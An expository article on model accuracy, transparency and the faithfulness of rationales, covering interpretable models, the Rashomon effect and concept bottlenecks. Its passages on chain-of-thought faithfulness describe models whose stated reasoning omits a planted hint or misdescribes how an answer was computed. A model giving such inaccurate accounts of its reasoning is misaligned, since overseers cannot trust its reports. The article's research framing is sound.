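# Model accuracy, transparency and the quality of generated rationales

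## Accuracy, transparency and the quality of a rationale

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a question in English, into an output, such as a decision or an answer. Its accuracy is how often its outputs are correct on cases it was not trained on. Its transparency is how well a person can follow the computation that leads from input to output. Many models also give reasons for an output, called a rationale, either as selected parts of the input or as free text. A model can do well on one of accuracy, transparency and rationale quality and badly on the other two, so an accurate model may give poor reasons and a readable one may not deserve trust.

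### Models, language models and chains of thought

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but developers build most current AI models by training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. The program is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The finished model is the network with its final weights. Developers train large language models on large amounts of text so that the models can write, translate or summarise. They now also train language models to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, because it helps the models solve harder problems.

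A riddle in the same report describes something dark in the morning light that people grind and then drown. A system without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube" but still gave a reason for every line, claiming for instance that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

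When someone calls a model "interpretable", the word can mean several things. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sorted the meanings into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an already trained model that a separate method produces, and it may be useful without revealing the mechanism at all. Transparency can hold at three levels:

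- The whole model. A person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. Lipton's word for this is simulatability.
- The parts. Each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. In a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions, one question might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- The training algorithm. Someone can prove how training will turn out, for instance that it will settle on a single solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They do not exist for modern neural networks.

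Under this scheme, no family of models is inherently transparent. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

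Understanding also depends on the reader. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding how a model operates but does not guarantee it. They cite a finding that people shown a drawing of a decision tree tend to name the top question as the most important, though it isn't necessarily. They consider a huge tree still transparent, but nobody can take in the whole tree, only the short path of questions that applied to one case.

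A model is opaque if people cannot follow its computation, even when they have its code and all its weights. Language models are opaque in this sense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Lipton points out that people can explain their decisions even though their brains are opaque. Human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency, yet doctors and loan officers explain their decisions every day, and the process that explains a decision may be distinct from the one that makes it. If such explanations are useful from people, opacity alone is no reason to reject them from machines. But Lipton also notes that people's explanations can mislead, as admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" often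 disguise racial or gender discrimination. Some post-hoc explanations are more reliable. Sokol and Vogt give the example of statements of the form "with this one change to the input, the output would have been different". A separate algorithm can produce such a statement and it will be true of the model, though only for the case at hand.

### What caused the output, and why it is correct

Someone who asks for an explanation of an output may want either of two things, which the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks "Why is it the case that p?" assumes that p is true and wants to know what accounts for it, such as why the television equipment on the Ranger VI probe failed. Someone who asks "Why should it be believed that p?" leaves the truth of p open and wants grounds for believing it, which is the natural response to a forecast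 that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic.

Suppose a lender's model outputs "decline". Explaining which inputs and calculations led to that output is different from giving reasons to believe that the applicant would not repay. Hempel held that an adequate explanation of why p is the case also supplies potential grounds for believing p. In a causal account of the model, p is the statement that the model output "decline", which nobody doubted. The account does not thereby supply grounds for believing that the applicant would not repay, because that is a different statement, about the applicant rather than the model.

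Philosophers of action similarly distinguish reasons that favour an act from reasons that move someone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. But the government may have imposed it to enrich ministers who had invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. In that case, a minister who cites obesity gives a sound argument for the tax but misstates why the government imposed it.

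Anthropic's researchers found a real case of this in arithmetic. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network computes a rough estimate of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a perfectly good demonstration that the answer is 95, but it is not how the network arrived there. (The tracing is itself partial. Anthropic says its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, and may add artefacts of their own.)

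This kind of mismatch should not be surprising. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a language model that explains an answer it has already given runs a further computation that starts from that answer. This computation is not guaranteed to involve whatever drove the original decision, and may only work backwards from the answer to a plausible story.

Transparency therefore lets a reader see directly what caused an output, by following the computation. It helps only indirectly in judging whether the output is correct, because the reader also needs outside knowledge. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might learn to label everything orange a basketball, and would score well on new pictures of the same sort. If the rule were readable, a person would see the problem at once, but only because they already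 know that other things, such as pumpkins, are orange.

A rationale can also be sound when the model that produced it is opaque. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical chain of thought for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm: the squares sum to 169, so the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. Anyone who knows school geometry can confirm each step without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. Someone who only wants the perimeter therefore has little need to know what caused the network to give that answer. The causes matter much more for a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay over five years, because nobody can check it when it is made.

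### Four ways to judge a rationale

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. This form of the distinction owes most to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who criticized researchers for conflating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, whether or not the model was correct.

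Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other. Some researchers had treated attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some input words more weight than others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness measured by degree. Every explanation simplifies the computation and so departs from it somewhere, which means nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Researchers haven't settled how to measure the degree. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these can capture different aspects of faithfulness.

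Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more exactly for chains of thought. The text is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, but it need not report every calculation. Suppose someone adds a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", to the triangle problem, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The chain of thought is then unfaithful because it omits the hint that determined the answer.

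A model that uses a wrong method and describes it accurately gives a faithful account of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept this, saying that logical soundness is not strictly required, but they then list soundness among conditions they call jointly necessary. These statements are hard to reconcile. If faithfulness is about causes, soundness cannot be a requirement.

A good deal of research assumes that chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 217 of them based a central claim on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the computation.

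Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, either from the model itself, as in Lipton's usage, or from its explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can predict outputs from explanations. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said it was not. The explanation was factually sound but misled the reader about how the model would answer a related question.

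Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be human. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes much the same view but also allows language models as judges. On that view, a printout of the raw weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless, since nobody could predict anything from it. If faithfulness instead means naming the true cause, simulatability is less closely tied to it, because a stated reason that only correlates with the true cause can still predict outputs quite well.

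Error verifiability, a term from *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is how well a rationale lets a reader who is deciding whether to accept an answer tell if it is correct. The reader's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and by whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing any rationale. They then measure the rater's success rate with the rationale in each group and average the four rates equally. A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups of correct answers and 0 in both groups of incorrect ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

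A rationale can improve users' performance without being at all faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they look sensible only when the output is correct, even though they don't show what the model used.

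### One loan application, three models

A model can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a woman earns $4,000 a month, pays $2,200 of it towards existing debts, has held the same job for six years, and applies to three banks for a $10,000 loan. Suppose also that she would fall behind on the repayments, so "decline" is the correct output.

The first bank's model is a single rule: approve anyone with at least two years in the same job. It approves the applicant, and anyone can see that the stated reason, her six years in the job, is exactly what produced the decision. But that is a weak reason to expect her to repay when 55% of her pay already goes to creditors, and the rule is right for only 65 applicants in 100.

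The second bank uses a large neural network that is right for 90 in 100 applicants. The bank declines her and explains in its letter that debt payments take more than half her income. That is true and is a good reason to decline, but the deciding factor in the network's output was her postcode.

The third bank uses another large network, equally accurate and impossible to follow. Its letter contains the identical sentence, and in this case the debt was in fact the deciding factor.

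| Model | Correct per 100 applicants | Can a person follow the computation? | Did the stated reason cause the output? | Does the stated reason support the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | 65 | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Opaque, false reason | 90 | No | No | Yes |
| Opaque, true reason | 90 | No | Yes | Yes |

The letters from the second and third banks are identical, so they are equally plausible. But when she cuts her debt payments to $800 a month and applies again, the third bank approves her and the second turns her down as before. Lipton's rejected applicant wants reasons that help to strengthen the next application or contest a flawed premise, and the second bank's letter helps with neither. If the postcode is a proxy for race, the letter also conceals the fact most relevant to whether the decision was legal.

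The table has no column for error verifiability, because it depends on how a rationale works across many applications. The crude rule might do rather well on it. If the only reason given for an approval is "six years in the job", a loan officer can tell that debt played no part in the decision and can overrule the model. But if the second bank's network produces the debt sentence as often for mistaken refusals as for correct ones, the sentence doesn't help the officer tell them apart.

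Under these definitions, a model can be both accurate and transparent. A fourth bank could have a rule that people can read and that is right 90 times in 100. The readable model here is inaccurate only because the example was set up that way, though this matches a common belief that accuracy and transparency conflict.

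## When a simple transparent model is as accurate as an opaque one

A chart published in 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows learning methods becoming more accurate as they become harder to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She argues that accuracy and transparency do not conflict in general. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns are meaningful by themselves, such as age, debt or number of earlier arrests. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as neural networks on such tables once the data is properly prepared.

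### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The model checks them in order and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives a list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
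- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with one earlier offence matches none of the first three lines, so the prediction is no arrest. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list with 33% error scores 0.36, which is better than the 0.365 of a four-rule list with 32.5% error, because lower scores are better. Older methods add whichever condition looks best at each step, so they can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Searching all possible lists is computationally hard in general, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data in this example.

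A generalized additive model gives points for each input and adds them up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that turns one input into a number of points. The curves can bend, unlike the straight lines in a linear model. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

For the loan applicant who pays 55% of her income towards debts, the baseline might be −1.2, and the curves might give 1.9 for that level of debt, −0.5 for six years in the same job and 0.2 for an income of $4,000 a month. These add up to a score of 0.4, which means a 60% chance that she falls behind. If she cuts her payments to 20% of income and the curve gives −0.3 at that point, the score drops to −1.8 and the chance to 14%. Anyone can see which input contributed most to the refusal and how much it would have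 to change.

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pair term is useful when the effect of one input depends on another. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows a related model that uses only pair terms to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One term adds points for female passengers in first class. For one passenger, the baseline is −0.010 and the three pair terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. These add up to about −1.92, which converts to a 13% chance of survival.

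### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

Rudin's best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, while the three-rule list uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on records from Broward County, Florida.

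The long questionnaire therefore did not improve accuracy there, and in practice it may reduce it. If people get 1% of entries wrong on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. But the comparison is only limited evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is secret rather than opaque. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks that people could follow it if its owner published it.

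Credit data provide a better test. In 2018 FICO, a large American credit-scoring company, ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models on the competition's data, which have 23 inputs per applicant. An additive model was the most accurate at 73.8%, followed by logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, at 73.1%. Boosted trees reached 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 69.7%. Most of these differences are too small to matter, since each figure varied by about two points between test sets. Still, the results show no sign that transparency reduced accuracy, and even a single decision tree with seven end points got about 72%.

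Transparency can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Fixing these improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

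Rudin argues this from experience and does not present it as a proof. She allows that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but says she has not come across one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or credit. She also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the gaps between methods, because researchers tune their own method harder than its rivals and reviewers often reject papers that report small gains. That's a fair point, but it applies equally to researchers who invent transparent models. One of her policy proposals would avoid the problem by requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent ones are on the same task.

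### Why a simple accurate model might exist

Many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into something measurable. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss, and let θ be a small margin. Then

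Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of F

If the best model has a 28% error rate and θ is five points, every model with an error rate of 33% or less belongs to the set. If 2,000 models out of a million qualify, the ratio is 0.2%.

Semenova and her co-authors argue that a large Rashomon set in a complex class implies that simpler accurate models exist. The argument goes as follows:

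1. Take a complex class and a simple class inside it, such as deep trees and shallow trees.
2. Assume that the simple class covers the complex one. Every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how far apart two models' outputs are.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models within distance δ of each other differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
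4. Suppose the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain whole balls of radius δ. Each ball contains a simple model, and that model is in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best. If B such balls fit without overlapping, there are at least B simple accurate models.

Under the covering assumption, every good complex model has a simple neighbour. The best complex model therefore has one too, and that neighbour is at most Kδ worse, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set provides more simple models to choose from, which helps someone who also wants the model to be fair or to match what experts know, but it does not make up for a simple class that lacks good approximations.

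Another version of the argument replaces covering with the assumption that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody chooses a simple class this way. This version also defines "good" as good on all future cases, which nobody can check.

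They then ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public tabular datasets, and estimated the Rashomon ratio for each dataset by sampling trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5% of each other, but they also sometimes performed alike when it was small. "Large" here meant around 10⁻³⁷ percent, because nearly all possible trees are useless. The example with 1% good models therefore does not reflect real data, where a random sample of any practical size would contain no good models. A 5% margin is also generous, and a lender who cares about two points of accuracy would not call those models equally good.

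The results suggest that an analyst can start with the easy step of running several standard algorithms. If they all perform about the same, the harder search for a transparent model is probably worth the effort.

The Rashomon effect also affects how a model's decisions are explained. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the share of available credit an applicant had used raised the loss of logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to the additive model. So two banks with equally accurate, fully transparent models could refuse the same person for different reasons. Each reason would be faithful to that bank's model, but not necessarily a cause of default.

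### Rudin's reply to Breiman

In a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's own Rashomon effect undermines this claim. The effect is that many different models can be about equally good, and when they are, some of them are likely to be simple.

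She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he considered were too weak. Some were linear, and a straight line fits poorly when, for example, the risk of re-offending falls with age and then levels off. Others were decision trees from CART, an algorithm he helped create in 1984. CART picks each question by a rule of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a good tree may exist even when CART finds a poor one. Current algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, which would have been impossible on a 1984 computer.

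Part of this dispute is about what counts as "simple". For Rudin, any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper is simple, including additive models with a dozen curves. She doesn't deny that linear regression is often less accurate than a neural network. Someone who accepts only models with three rules may still face Breiman's dilemma, the choice between accuracy and simplicity, on data where Rudin sees no conflict.

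### How noise narrows the gap

Rudin limits her reply to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, if two people leave prison with identical records and one finds a job while the other is arrested again, no model could have predicted the difference from their records.

Some arithmetic shows how noise shrinks the difference between two models. Suppose a model is correct with probability a, and someone then flips each label at random with probability q before scoring it. The model gets credit when it was right and the label stayed the same, which happens with probability a(1 − q). It also gets credit when it was wrong and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − a)q. Its measured accuracy is the sum of these:

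q + a(1 − 2q)

If q is 0.3, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4. If q is 0.5, both score 50%.

How reassuring this is depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the better model is still right about 10 more people in every 100, even though the test shows a difference of only 4 points. If the noise comes from chance events in people's lives, the recorded outcomes are correct and the real difference is 4 points.

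This arithmetic shrinks a gap but never closes it, except at q = 0.5. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give a fuller argument about what noise does to training. It has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. If each prediction is simply right or wrong and the error rate is e, the variance is e(1 − e). Flipping 30% of the labels turns a 10% error rate into 34%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.22.
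2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. A flexible model fits accidents in the training labels that won't recur.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they held back, and they switch to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four datasets and let held-back data decide how deep a tree should be, the best depth fell.
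4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is close to the best, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as the class grows. The researchers found this pattern on 19 datasets.

By the earlier argument, the larger ratio makes it more likely that an even simpler model would be accurate enough. The researchers also tested the link between noise and Rashomon sets directly. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. This much noise is realistic, as they cite reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

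Semenova and colleagues concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds. Their argument also depends on the amount of data. In their formula for how far performance on training data can differ from performance on new data, the term that grows with noise shrinks as the number of training cases rises. At the same level of noise, a lender with ten million records should therefore be able to use a more complex model than one with ten thousand.

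### Images, language and other tasks with little noise

The argument is weaker when the input almost determines the answer. As Rudin says, if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. With only 1% of labels flipped, a 10-point gap between two models still measures 9.8 points, so a more complex model that finds real structure keeps nearly all of its advantage. She thinks this is why huge neural networks dominate work on images and language but have made little difference to noisy problems.

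Images also lack meaningful columns. You can't tell from a single pixel whether the picture shows a chair, so a reader could easily follow a short list of rules about pixels and still learn nothing useful from it. The list would almost certainly be inaccurate too, since no shallow tree over pixels comes close to the accuracy of a good image network, and the covering assumption fails. Rudin accepted in 2018 that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw pixels and sound than for tables, though she argued that image networks could still be built with some transparency.

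The noise explanation fits language less well. The next word in a sentence is often a matter of chance, so predicting text is a noisy problem in her sense, but large networks do it far better than any simple model. The lack of ready-made, meaningful columns probably matters at least as much there as the amount of noise.

### Recent benchmarks

Koike used six public datasets to compare explainable boosting machines with two opaque models: a five-layer neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Three of the datasets involve predicting a quantity and are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a mistake. The other three are yes-or-no tasks scored by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

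| Dataset | Score | Boosting machine, single inputs | Boosting machine, with pairs | Better of the two opaque models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bike Sharing | RMSE (lower is better) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine Quality | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
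| Adult | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

The transparent model was no less accurate than the opaque ones on the yes-or-no tasks. On Bike Sharing, however, the error of the boosting machine without pairs was about two and a half times that of the best opaque model. Adding pairs halved the error, but it was still 22% higher than the opaque model's. Koike attributes the difference between the two versions to strong interactions between inputs. For example, the hour of the day presumably affects rentals differently on workdays and weekends, and a curve for the hour alone cannot show that. The transparent model also did about 5% worse on Wine Quality. The comparison covers only six datasets, and Koike ran XGBoost and the boosting machines on their default settings, so careful tuning could change the closer results.

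*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, but it covers only transparent models. It compares 16 methods with each other on 216 real tabular datasets, so its results don't show whether transparent models fall behind opaque ones, or by how much. They do show that the choice of transparent model can matter a lot. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, performed best when the task was to predict a quantity. On yes-or-no tasks, the best method varied from one dataset to the next. If an analyst tries only one transparent method and it performs poorly, the cause may be the choice of method rather than transparency itself.

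Trying several takes time, though. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for the smallest possible model take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

### Whether people understand simple models

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues found that people understood transparent models no better than opaque ones on two public-policy problems. This challenges an assumption that both sides of the debate tend to share, that people find small trees and linear models easier to understand. The researchers measured understanding in several ways, including whether people could predict a model's output, whether they could name its most important input, and how well they felt they understood it. They suggest that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them worse at such tasks. They also found no direct trade-off between a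 model's accuracy and how well people understood it.

These results concern simulatability and don't bear on Rudin's claim about accuracy. The reason a rule list gives is also still faithful when a particular reader fails to follow it, and an auditor with more time can check it. But the results weaken the case for simple models where the aim is to help a busy official or a rejected applicant, who may get little from a model they could in principle read.

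Koike makes a similar complaint about explainable boosting machines. People can plot each curve, but the curves for age and fare on the Titanic data were so irregular that it was hard to see a trend or compare them with what historians know. Koike's own model restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such terms it is easier to inspect but less accurate. Its error was 66.0 on Bike Sharing and 0.589 on California Housing, against 49.4 and 0.462 for the boosting machine with pairs. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and readability even among transparent models.

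### Passing the hard cases to an opaque model

Where an opaque model is more accurate, an organisation can still use a transparent model for some cases. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) train trees that answer some cases and pass the rest to an opaque model. The tree's questions lead each case to an end point, or leaf, which either gives an answer or defers.

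The rule for deferring to the opaque model adds a penalty λ for every case that goes without a readable explanation. Suppose 100 training cases reach a certain leaf of the tree, and the tree is wrong for 20 of them while the opaque model is wrong for 12. If λ is 0.05, the total for deferring is 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the opaque model handles the cases. If λ is 0.10, the total is 22, so the tree handles them. Raising λ gives more people a readable explanation but makes the answers somewhat less accurate.

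That loss of accuracy was small on average across the 15 datasets Schwartz and colleagues used. In one version, they took an ordinary CART tree and then decided which leaves should defer. Accuracy was 85.5% when the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the cases, and 83.9% when it had to handle at least three quarters. More elaborate ways of growing the tree made little difference on average.

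They also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species. The tree's input was 112 named concepts that a neural network had first detected in the picture, a layer called a concept bottleneck. The tree could answer 57% of the cases itself while the whole system stayed as accurate as a standard concept model, which uses a second neural network to get from concepts to species. For those 57%, the path through the tree fully determines the answer, so any other picture with the same concepts along that path would get the same answer. But the path doesn't show how the first network detected the concepts in the pixels.

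A hybrid gives reasons for the cases that its tree handles well, but people may most want a reason for the cases it defers. Pan, Wang and Hara's *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) lets the user choose, for each case, between the opaque model's prediction and a somewhat less accurate one from a companion rule that they can read. The researchers also asked more than a hundred people how much accuracy they would give up for such a rule. The answer probably depends on the use. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal might accept a loss of several percentage points, while a patient waiting for a diagnosis might accept none.

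## Building transparency into neural networks and language models

Pictures and text lack meaningful columns, but a developer can train a network to produce them as outputs, as with the concept bottleneck that supplied the inputs to the bird-species trees. Another approach removes nearly all of a network's connections so that people can trace the rest. Developers have tried both approaches on language models.

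### How a concept bottleneck works

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, credit the design to Koh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. It has two steps. A network first scores the named concepts, and the second step computes the output from those scores alone:

input x → concept scores c → output y

In the original version the second step is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of the scores. Training needs two kinds of label for every example, the correct output and the concepts that are present, and it minimises two losses together:

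total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss measures errors in the output. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and λ sets its weight. If λ were 0, the middle layer would be an ordinary hidden layer, with nothing tying its values to the concepts.

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a gull by scoring three features. It starts from −3 and adds 1 × the "hooked beak" score, 4 × the "webbed feet" score and 1 × the "white belly" score. For one photograph the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, so the total is −0.5, which converts to a 38% chance of a gull. A birdwatcher reads the scores, sees webbed feet in the picture and changes the "webbed feet" score from 0.2 to 1. This raises the total to 2.7 and the chance to 94%, with no retraining.

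Correcting a model's concept scores helps only if the mistake is in those scores and the person can recognise it. If the weight on webbed feet is too high, the model will classify a duck as a gull even when its concept scores are accurate.

### Leakage through concept scores

A strict bottleneck limits accuracy. If two species share every concept on the list, the second step cannot tell them apart, even when the photographs differ. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, express the limit as an inequality:

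I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts *C* can never hold more information about the answer *Y* than the input *X* does, and they usually hold less.

A network can get round this limit because its concept scores are decimals. Take crows and ravens, which both have black wings. If the developer trains both steps together, the prediction loss can push the first step to score "black wings" at about 0.90 for crows and 0.96 for ravens. Either score is a clear yes, so the concept loss barely changes. But the second step can now compute

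raven score = 100 × ("black wings" − 0.93)

which is −3 for a crow and +3 for a raven, or a 5% and a 95% chance of a raven. This is concept leakage. It raises accuracy because the score now carries information, perhaps about the shape of the tail, that no concept on the list covers. It also makes the explanation less faithful, since "raven, because its wings are black" leaves out what actually separated the two birds.

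Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. The explanation correctly shows how much the score affected the output, but the score's name describes only part of the information it carries.

Leakage also breaks test-time correction. If the birdwatcher correctly confirms that a crow's wings are black by setting the score to 1, the raven score jumps to +7 and the model assigns a 99.9% probability to the crow being a raven. This happens because the second step learned to use the second decimal place of the wing score.

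The standard remedy for leakage is to train the second step on the true concept labels instead of the first step's scores. These labels are only zeros and ones, and the prediction loss cannot influence the scores. This removes the extra accuracy from leakage, and the second step is not trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

Concept names can also be wrong from the start. Labelling is expensive, so developers often have another model do it. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models that handle both pictures and text on images of handwritten digits in increasingly strong shades of red. In most cases, the models disagreed about which of two images was redder, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped sides. For one of these two, the researchers recovered a perfect ranking by matching each image to examples already sorted by redness, so the network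 had encoded redness, but its answers did not reliably reflect it.

### The residual channel

Many designers accept that their list of concepts is incomplete and add a second route to the output:

output score = weighted sum of concepts + r(x)

The residual r(x) comes from an ordinary opaque network that can use anything in the input. Like leakage, it recovers accuracy by using information beyond the named concepts, but its contribution appears as a separate term instead of being hidden in the concept values. If the concepts add 0.4 to a score and the residual adds 2.3, a reader at least knows that most of the score is unexplained.

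The residual can also stop the concept part of the model from learning. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that recognises apples from the concepts "round" and "size", with a residual that picks up texture. If texture is the easier clue, the residual soon fits the training data and the concept part stops learning. They prevent this by training the concept part on its own loss. The residual learns to correct the concept part's errors, but its training never changes the concept part. Switching the residual off therefore gives exactly the same concept model as training without one.

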